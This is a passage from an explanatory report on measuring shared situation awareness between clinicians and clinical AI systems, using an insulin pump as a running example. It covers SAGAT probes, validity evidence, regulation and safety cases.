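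Suppose the shared display above the patient's bed shows "feed off until six", and at three the hospital cancels the procedure the feed was stopped for. Everyone who reads the display agrees about the feed, and the insulin pump's settings match the display. The entry still accurately records the doctor's decision, but the reason for that decision no longer applies, and the patient may go without food for three more hours.

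Lindley and colleagues studied two research teams and their own group at Microsoft Research. Members of a machine learning team believed they shared an objective, but they understood its priorities in subtly different ways and often did not notice until the next meeting. AI agents increased the team's output and widened the gap between what the team had produced and what any one person understood. In a scientific team, though, an AI agent helped expose such differences. It asked the group structured questions before an analysis began, and three people gave three different answers to one of them.

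The paper describes a cycle in which a team builds a basis for acting together, acts on it, drifts apart and rebuilds it. Drift can be harmless or even useful, since specialists ought to see different things. Lindley and colleagues therefore advise rebuilding mainly at "consequential moments", when someone is about to act on information that may be out of date and a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread to others. This advice is a more practical answer to Lou and colleagues than checking everything more often, because it reserves people's attention for the decisions that most need it. But it comes from small studies of office and research work, and nobody has yet tested it as a way of running a team.

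For the patient with the insulin pump, such moments would include restarting the feed, raising the pump's upper limit, moving the patient to another ward and installing new software. Before any of these, the pump could list the few entries its dosing depends on, showing who made each one and when. It could also show the reason for "feed off until six", so that a nurse who knew the procedure had been cancelled would see that the entry no longer applied.

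## Measuring shared awareness and testing it before use

A hospital could test a list like that in a simulator. An instructor playing the doctor cancels the procedure, but the shared display still shows "feed off until six". At a random moment, the instructor stops the simulation, covers the screens and asks the nurse whether the feed should still be off.

SAGAT is one of several ways to measure SA. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 systematic reviews from health care, driving, sport and other fields. The reviews covered at least 477 studies and 38 measurement tools, which fall into four families.

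| Family | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Self-ratings | People rate their own awareness afterwards | Facts they don't know they are missing |
| Observer ratings | A trained observer scores what people do and say | Whatever people know but don't show |
| Probes | People answer factual questions about the situation | Whatever nobody thought to ask |
| Physiological measures | Instruments record gaze, heart rate or brain activity | Whether people understood what they saw |

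Self-ratings are cheap and easy to collect, but a nurse who hasn't noticed that the insulin pump changed its rate has no reason to rate their own awareness lower. Most studies that compared SART, the best-known self-rating scale, with factual questions found no significant correlation. Self-ratings seem to reflect confidence and workload, and people tend to rate themselves higher when the case went well. Confidence is still worth measuring alongside accuracy, because a nurse who is wrong but confident is unlikely to check.

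Observer ratings are popular in health care, usually as part of a wider score for teamwork and decision-making. Observers often agree less about SA than about the other categories, presumably because they can hear communication directly but have to infer what someone understands.

Eye tracking runs continuously and doesn't interrupt anyone, but it mainly measures perception and is sensitive to workload, emotion and lighting. Of ten studies that compared it with SAGAT or a variant, four found a significant correlation. In a study by Festor and colleagues, intensive care physicians looked longer at the AI screen when its advice was unsafe, but their gaze could not show what they had understood.

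### SAGAT step by step

SAGAT is the most widely studied kind of probe. In *Real-time assessment of triage nurse situational awareness*, Alfuraydi and Al-Moteri (2025) used it with 40 nurses in two Saudi emergency departments. The nurses were deciding, without any AI, how urgently real patients needed to see a doctor. The study shows the steps of SAGAT and what changes when a test moves from a simulator to a working hospital.

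1. Researchers work out the SA requirements of the job and write questions with answers they can check. Alfuraydi and Al-Moteri started with 35 questions, dropped five after a pilot, and dropped three more because experts did not rate them relevant enough.
2. Participants practise. Moens and colleagues recommend three to five training trials.
3. The researchers freeze the simulation at random moments and hide the displays. Moens and colleagues advise waiting at least three minutes, then freezing two or three times per scenario for no more than two minutes each. The triage nurses' pauses lasted about 30 seconds.
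4. Participants answer questions on all three levels, ideally 10 to 15 per freeze. The triage nurses got six. Examples include "Where is the ECG machine located?" and "What is the current blood pressure reading of the patient?" Others asked how urgent the case was and which findings threatened the patient's condition.
5. The researchers compare the answers with the facts. In the triage study, the observer had recorded the patient's details and had moved some of the equipment beforehand. The patient's doctor helped to check the projections.
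6. The researchers analyse each level or question separately, since a single total can hide the kind of awareness that is missing.

Of the 40 triage nurses, 52.5% were right about their surroundings, 50% about the patient's details, 62.5% about what the details meant, and 67.5% about what would happen next. Only four nurses were right on all four measures, which Alfuraydi and Al-Moteri call particularly concerning. But we would expect four or five such nurses if the measures were independent, so the low figure mostly reflects how hard it is to pass four tests at once.

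More nurses could project than perceive, which is odd if projection builds on perception. Nurses who knew the patient's details also tended to do worse on comprehension. Alfuraydi and Al-Moteri suggest that gathering facts leaves less attention for interpreting them. Alternatively, experienced nurses may be able to tell that a patient is very ill without remembering the exact blood pressure. A test for the insulin pump should therefore cover both the current rate and whether it is rising or falling.

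The study also linked better perception of patient details to playing video games, and its conclusion recommends such games for nurses. The recommendation goes well beyond the evidence. The researchers tested 40 relationships between nurses' characteristics and their awareness, and three were significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about two.

Unlike in a simulation, the patient's condition keeps changing when real work is frozen. The researchers paused the nurses only at non-critical moments, which was necessary for safety but probably missed the times when awareness was worst.

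### How strong the evidence for SAGAT is

Moens and colleagues found more evidence of validity for SAGAT than for any other tool and call it the current gold standard. One test of validity is sensitivity, here the share of studies in which SAGAT detected a difference in awareness that researchers expected, such as between novices and experts. Its sensitivity was 85.5% across 152 studies. It was 94% in the 64 studies that followed the recommended procedure, which implies about 80% in the others.

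Health care studies often depart from the procedure. *Virtual reality simulation with eye-tracking feedback versus mannequin-based training for situational awareness* describes a trauma exercise with freezes at fixed times, 3, 7 and 11 minutes after the start. *‘Situation awareness’ in midwifery practice* discusses a study that asked all its questions after the simulation had ended. By then, participants may remember how the case turned out but not what they understood during it.

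The sensitivity figures are inflated. All the evidence of validity that Moens and colleagues found for SAGAT comes from reviews by Endsley, who developed it, although those reviews cover more than 200 studies by many researchers. Journals may also be less likely to publish a study that found no difference. If a study analyses ten independent questions separately at the 5% level, without correcting for multiple comparisons, it has about a 40% chance of finding at least one false difference.

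There is less evidence that SAGAT is reliable. In one study of nursing students, a measure of how consistently the questions tested the same thing ranged from 0.37 to 0.72. A common minimum is 0.7. Low consistency matters less for SAGAT than for a personality test, since a nurse can know a patient's blood sugar without knowing the insulin rate. But it is another reason not to combine the answers into one score.

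The main usability complaint about SAGAT is that participants sometimes find its freezes disruptive, although none of 11 studies found that it harmed performance or increased workload. The questions may also alert participants to things they would otherwise have missed. An alternative called SPAM avoids freezes by asking questions while participants keep working with the displays visible. However, 6 of 15 studies found that SPAM harmed performance or increased workload, and its sensitivity was only 64%. SAGAT takes more preparation than a standard questionnaire because researchers have to write new questions for each job.

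### Probing a clinician and a system together

SAGAT usually tests people, but researchers could ask an AI system the same questions at the same moment. *Measuring and Predicting Shared Situation Awareness in Teams* (Saner, Bolstad and colleagues, 2009) describes five possible results when two team members answer the same question. Both are right, only the first is right, only the second is right, both give the same wrong answer, or they give different wrong answers.

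Suppose a nurse and the insulin pump answer the same ten questions about information they both need, such as whether the feed is running and where the blood sugar is heading. The nurse gets eight right, the pump gets seven right, and both are right on six. They give the same wrong answer to one question. The right-hand column shows what would happen if the nurse copied all the pump's answers instead.

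| Result | Nurse judges independently | Nurse copies the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 6 | 7 |
| Only the nurse right | 2 | 0 |
| Only the pump right | 1 | 0 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 1 | 3 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 0 | 0 |
| Agreement | 70% | 100% |
| Correct shared awareness | 60% | 70% |
| At least one of them right | 90% | 70% |

When the nurse judges independently, agreement is 70%, but one of those seven agreements is a shared mistake, so correct shared awareness is 60%. Saner and colleagues hold that two people share awareness only when their understanding is both similar and accurate. *Accuracy and Similarity of Team Situation Awareness in Simulated Air Combat* (Mansikka, Harris and Virtanen, 2023) makes the same distinction for fighter pilots, who can all be wrong in the same way.

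When the nurse copies the pump, agreement rises to 100%, and even correct shared awareness rises from 60% to 70%. But the team becomes less safe, because the nurse can no longer catch any of the pump's three mistakes. A nurse working independently could have caught two of them. A hospital should therefore also report how often at least one of the two was right, and which one it was.

High agreement with an AI can be a warning sign. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023), an experiment outside medicine, compared people's first judgements with an AI's as a "crude measure" of shared awareness. The AI was right 60% of the time, so the ideal level of agreement was 60%. Anyone who agreed with it more often shared some of its mistakes.

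If every question has a yes or no answer, two people who are both wrong will always give the same answer, and two who guess at random will agree half the time. It is better to ask when the feed will restart than whether it will. Saner and colleagues also warn against counting only the true facts that people report. Someone may report seven facts when there are seven to know, but get two wrong and miss two true ones.

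Ten questions are too few to judge the pump. If they were a random sample of everything that matters, six right answers out of ten would be compatible with a true figure anywhere from 26% to 88%. The questions also differ in importance. A shared mistake about the feed could harm the patient within hours, whereas one about the size of the syringe probably wouldn't.

### Getting answers from the system

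Lou and colleagues criticize the field for mostly treating the internal states of AI as unobservable or irrelevant and for judging teams by measures of the people alone. They argue that to test a system's comprehension, researchers need to see, in a form they can interpret, how it represents the task and what it infers about people's intentions.

This is feasible for the insulin pump because its model includes estimates of the patient's blood sugar, insulin sensitivity and feeding, which its software could save at the moment of the freeze. The saved record would also provide the correct answers to questions about the pump itself, such as which feeding estimate it was using.

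A system that outputs only a risk score is much harder to probe. Researchers can't get an answer about the feed from a 30% risk of low blood sugar, for example, and they can't mark that figure right or wrong for a single patient.

Researchers could learn more by running a copy of the software with one input changed, such as whether the patient is being fed. If the score stays the same, the software is not using that information for this patient. If the score changes, feeding affects it, but the researchers still don't know whether the software combines feeding and insulin sensibly. They should record questions the system can't answer separately from those it answers wrongly. If it can answer only two of ten questions, the joint test covers only those two.

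A language model can answer all ten questions in words, but its answers are new outputs and may not match whatever led to its earlier recommendation. One check would be to correct a fact the model got wrong and see whether its recommendation changes accordingly.

Gao and colleagues object to the whole method because they regard a team's awareness as a property of the entire system, and they think researchers can't divide it into parts and measure each separately. They recommend considering methods such as CAST, in which researchers introduce an obstacle and observe how the team notices it and coordinates a response. For the insulin pump, an instructor could secretly stop the feed and time how long it takes somebody to correct the pump.

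This fits the distributed account of SA well, and it tests the links between people and devices directly. But a slow response could mean that nobody noticed, that the nurse noticed but didn't tell the doctor, or that both knew but couldn't work the pump. Freeze questions can help tell these causes apart, so a hospital would do well to use both methods. Moens and colleagues found few tools for measuring a whole system's awareness, and most of the work they found modelled it instead.

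### What studies of clinical AI measure instead

Most studies of clinical AI measure trust, reliance, acceptance or performance rather than shared awareness. In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) criticise the field's focus on these four measures, which they abbreviate to TRAP. Studies often treat reliance as a choice between accepting and rejecting the AI's advice, although clinicians may adopt only part of it. Experiments may also give the AI a role it wouldn't have on a ward, or test only the part of the clinician's job that the AI performs. For example, a wrong diagnosis from the AI counts as misleading even if it would have prompted a useful test in practice.

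Their main concern is that these measures miss ways in which AI is valuable to clinicians. The measures also show little about what clinicians understand. A nurse who accepts a correct insulin rate without knowing why it is correct will score well on acceptance and performance, but may be unable to tell when the next rate is wrong.

Some studies claim to measure understanding by asking users for their opinions. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists questionnaire items that researchers have used, including "Do you trust the AI assistance?" under trust and "Was the AI system misleading or clear?" under understanding. Users could rate a clear but wrong explanation highly on both.

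No published study appears to have measured clinicians' SA directly, by scoring their answers to factual questions about the patient, while they used a working AI system. The developers of CONCERN used SAGAT with prototypes of their display, but they analysed the sessions for clinicians' opinions. Several other studies come close in different ways:

- *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested a working system, but measured diagnostic performance, workflow, acceptability and signs of over-reliance.
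- *Artificial Intelligence-Based Adaptive Simulation Integrated With a Workforce Decision-Support System* used ChatGPT in a simulation for nurses and included situational awareness among the leadership behaviours it was meant to bring out.
- Wolf, Grundgeiger and colleagues (2025), in *How a Clinical Decision Support System Changed the Diagnosis Process*, studied 14 anaesthetic teams in a simulated emergency, half of them with a prototype. They measured workload and time to diagnosis, and analysed the teams' conversations to see how the members reached a common understanding.

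Conversation analysis deserves more use because it can show how a fact reaches, or fails to reach, the person who needs it. Wolf and colleagues found that the prototype they studied gave nurses a stronger role in the diagnosis but made the teams' decision-making more uniform. Recordings can't show what people knew but didn't mention, so this method also works best alongside factual questions.

In the largest of the joint tests, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses rated their concern about ten patients from 0 to 10 (Ohio State University, *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings*, 2025). Accurate AI predictions improved their performance by 50% to 60%. The most inaccurate predictions worsened it by more than 100%, which presumably means that participants became more concerned about the stable patients than about those heading for an emergency. Morey, Rayo and Woods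 (2025), who ran the experiment, argue in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* that developers should test people and AI together, with the AI performing well, moderately and badly.

The patient's data were on the screen throughout, and in some conditions the AI marked the relevant findings, but the marking made little difference once participants saw the AI's prediction. A rating of concern comes close to measuring projection, but it doesn't show whether participants overlooked the contrary data or saw them and trusted the prediction more. Two or three factual questions per patient would have helped to distinguish these. A hospital would need to know which happened, because better displays might fix the first problem but not the second.

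### What the rules require

Rules in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom address human oversight and testing with users, but none of the main ones prescribes a measure of situation awareness.

The EU's AI Act comes closest in its wording. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI so that the people overseeing it can understand its abilities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. A SAGAT test would be a natural way to show several of these, but the article doesn't require one. Under the Act's original timetable, these duties apply to AI in medical devices only from August 2027. Until then, manufacturers must follow the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which requires them to reduce the risk of errors in use and to consider users' training and working conditions.

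The US FDA's 2016 guidance on human factors recommends that manufacturers test devices in realistic simulated use, with at least 15 people from each distinct group of users. It also recommends asking participants about essential knowledge that observers can't see in their actions. Manufacturers could easily add questions about the patient's current state. The 2016 guidance is not binding and does not single out SA, but the FDA's guidance on closed-loop devices does treat loss of awareness as a hazard.

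In the United States, some decision-support software is not regulated as a medical device. One condition is that the software is meant to let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The law does not require developers to show by experiment that clinicians do this.

The UK's device regulations also require manufacturers to reduce the risk of errors in use. England has two clinical safety standards for health software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use it. Both require a written safety case. In 2021 the British, American and Canadian regulators jointly published non-binding principles for machine learning in medical devices, one of which is to focus on the performance of the human-AI team and not only on the model.

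*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 140 studies published between 2015 and October 2025 and found a persistent mismatch between the expectations for human oversight in governance documents and what studies evaluate. A manufacturer can therefore meet its obligations by showing that nurses can press the override button, without showing that they would know when to use it.

### Safety cases

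A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Industries such as nuclear power and aviation have long used safety cases, and researchers at the University of York have adapted the approach to AI. Their method for machine learning, AMLAS, has six stages, from defining the scope and safety requirements through data, training and verification to deployment. At each stage, developers gather evidence and write down how it supports a specific claim about safety.

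AMLAS deals mainly with the machine learning component. York's guidance for health care, which Sujan wrote as *Considering human-machine interaction*, treats AI as one element in a system of people and technology. A safety case for the insulin pump would need to cover both the software and the people. The part about feeding might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Result that would count against it |
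|---|---|---|
| Nurses know whether the feed is running | Freeze questions in simulated shifts | Nurses repeat the pump's wrong assumption |
| Nurses know what the pump assumes about the feed | Freeze questions, checked against the pump's saved estimates | Nurses know the feed is off but think the pump has registered it |
| Somebody corrects the pump in time | An instructor secretly stops the feed and times the response | Blood sugar falls below 4.4 mmol/L first |
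| The simulator results hold on the ward | Records from a closely supervised first period of use | Corrections take longer than in the simulator |

The layout makes it harder to substitute one kind of evidence for another. Neither a high trust score nor accurate forecasts on past patients would support any of these four claims. The hospital should set the pass marks before the test, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results.

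The number of participants limits what a test can show. If all 15 nurses in a simulation correct the pump in time, the true failure rate could still be as high as 18%, using a one-sided 95% confidence limit. To show that the rate is below 5%, the hospital would need to test 59 nurses without a failure. The FDA's minimum of 15 participants is meant for finding design problems and is less suited to estimating how often a rare failure will occur.

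Preparation can also make results look too good. Shaikh and Eppich recommend a briefing before each simulation on the AI's role, scope and known limits. This is good teaching, but a safety test should include some nurses whose training was months ago, because nurses who heard five minutes ago that the pump doesn't detect feeding will probably do better than they will.

The claim about the ward needs its own evidence, because conditions there can differ from test conditions. CIEHF describes software from Google Health that matched specialists at detecting diabetic eye disease in stored images. When clinics in Thailand adopted the software, it rejected many photographs that human readers could have used. Staff spent time retaking them, and slow internet connections caused backlogs.

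A serious weakness of safety cases is that the people who write them usually want the system approved. After a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire in 2006 and 14 people died, an official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because those involved had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. A hospital can reduce this risk by asking someone outside the project to look for evidence against each claim, and by including trials in which the pump is badly wrong, as Morey and colleagues recommend. It also has to repeat the relevant tests when the software changes.
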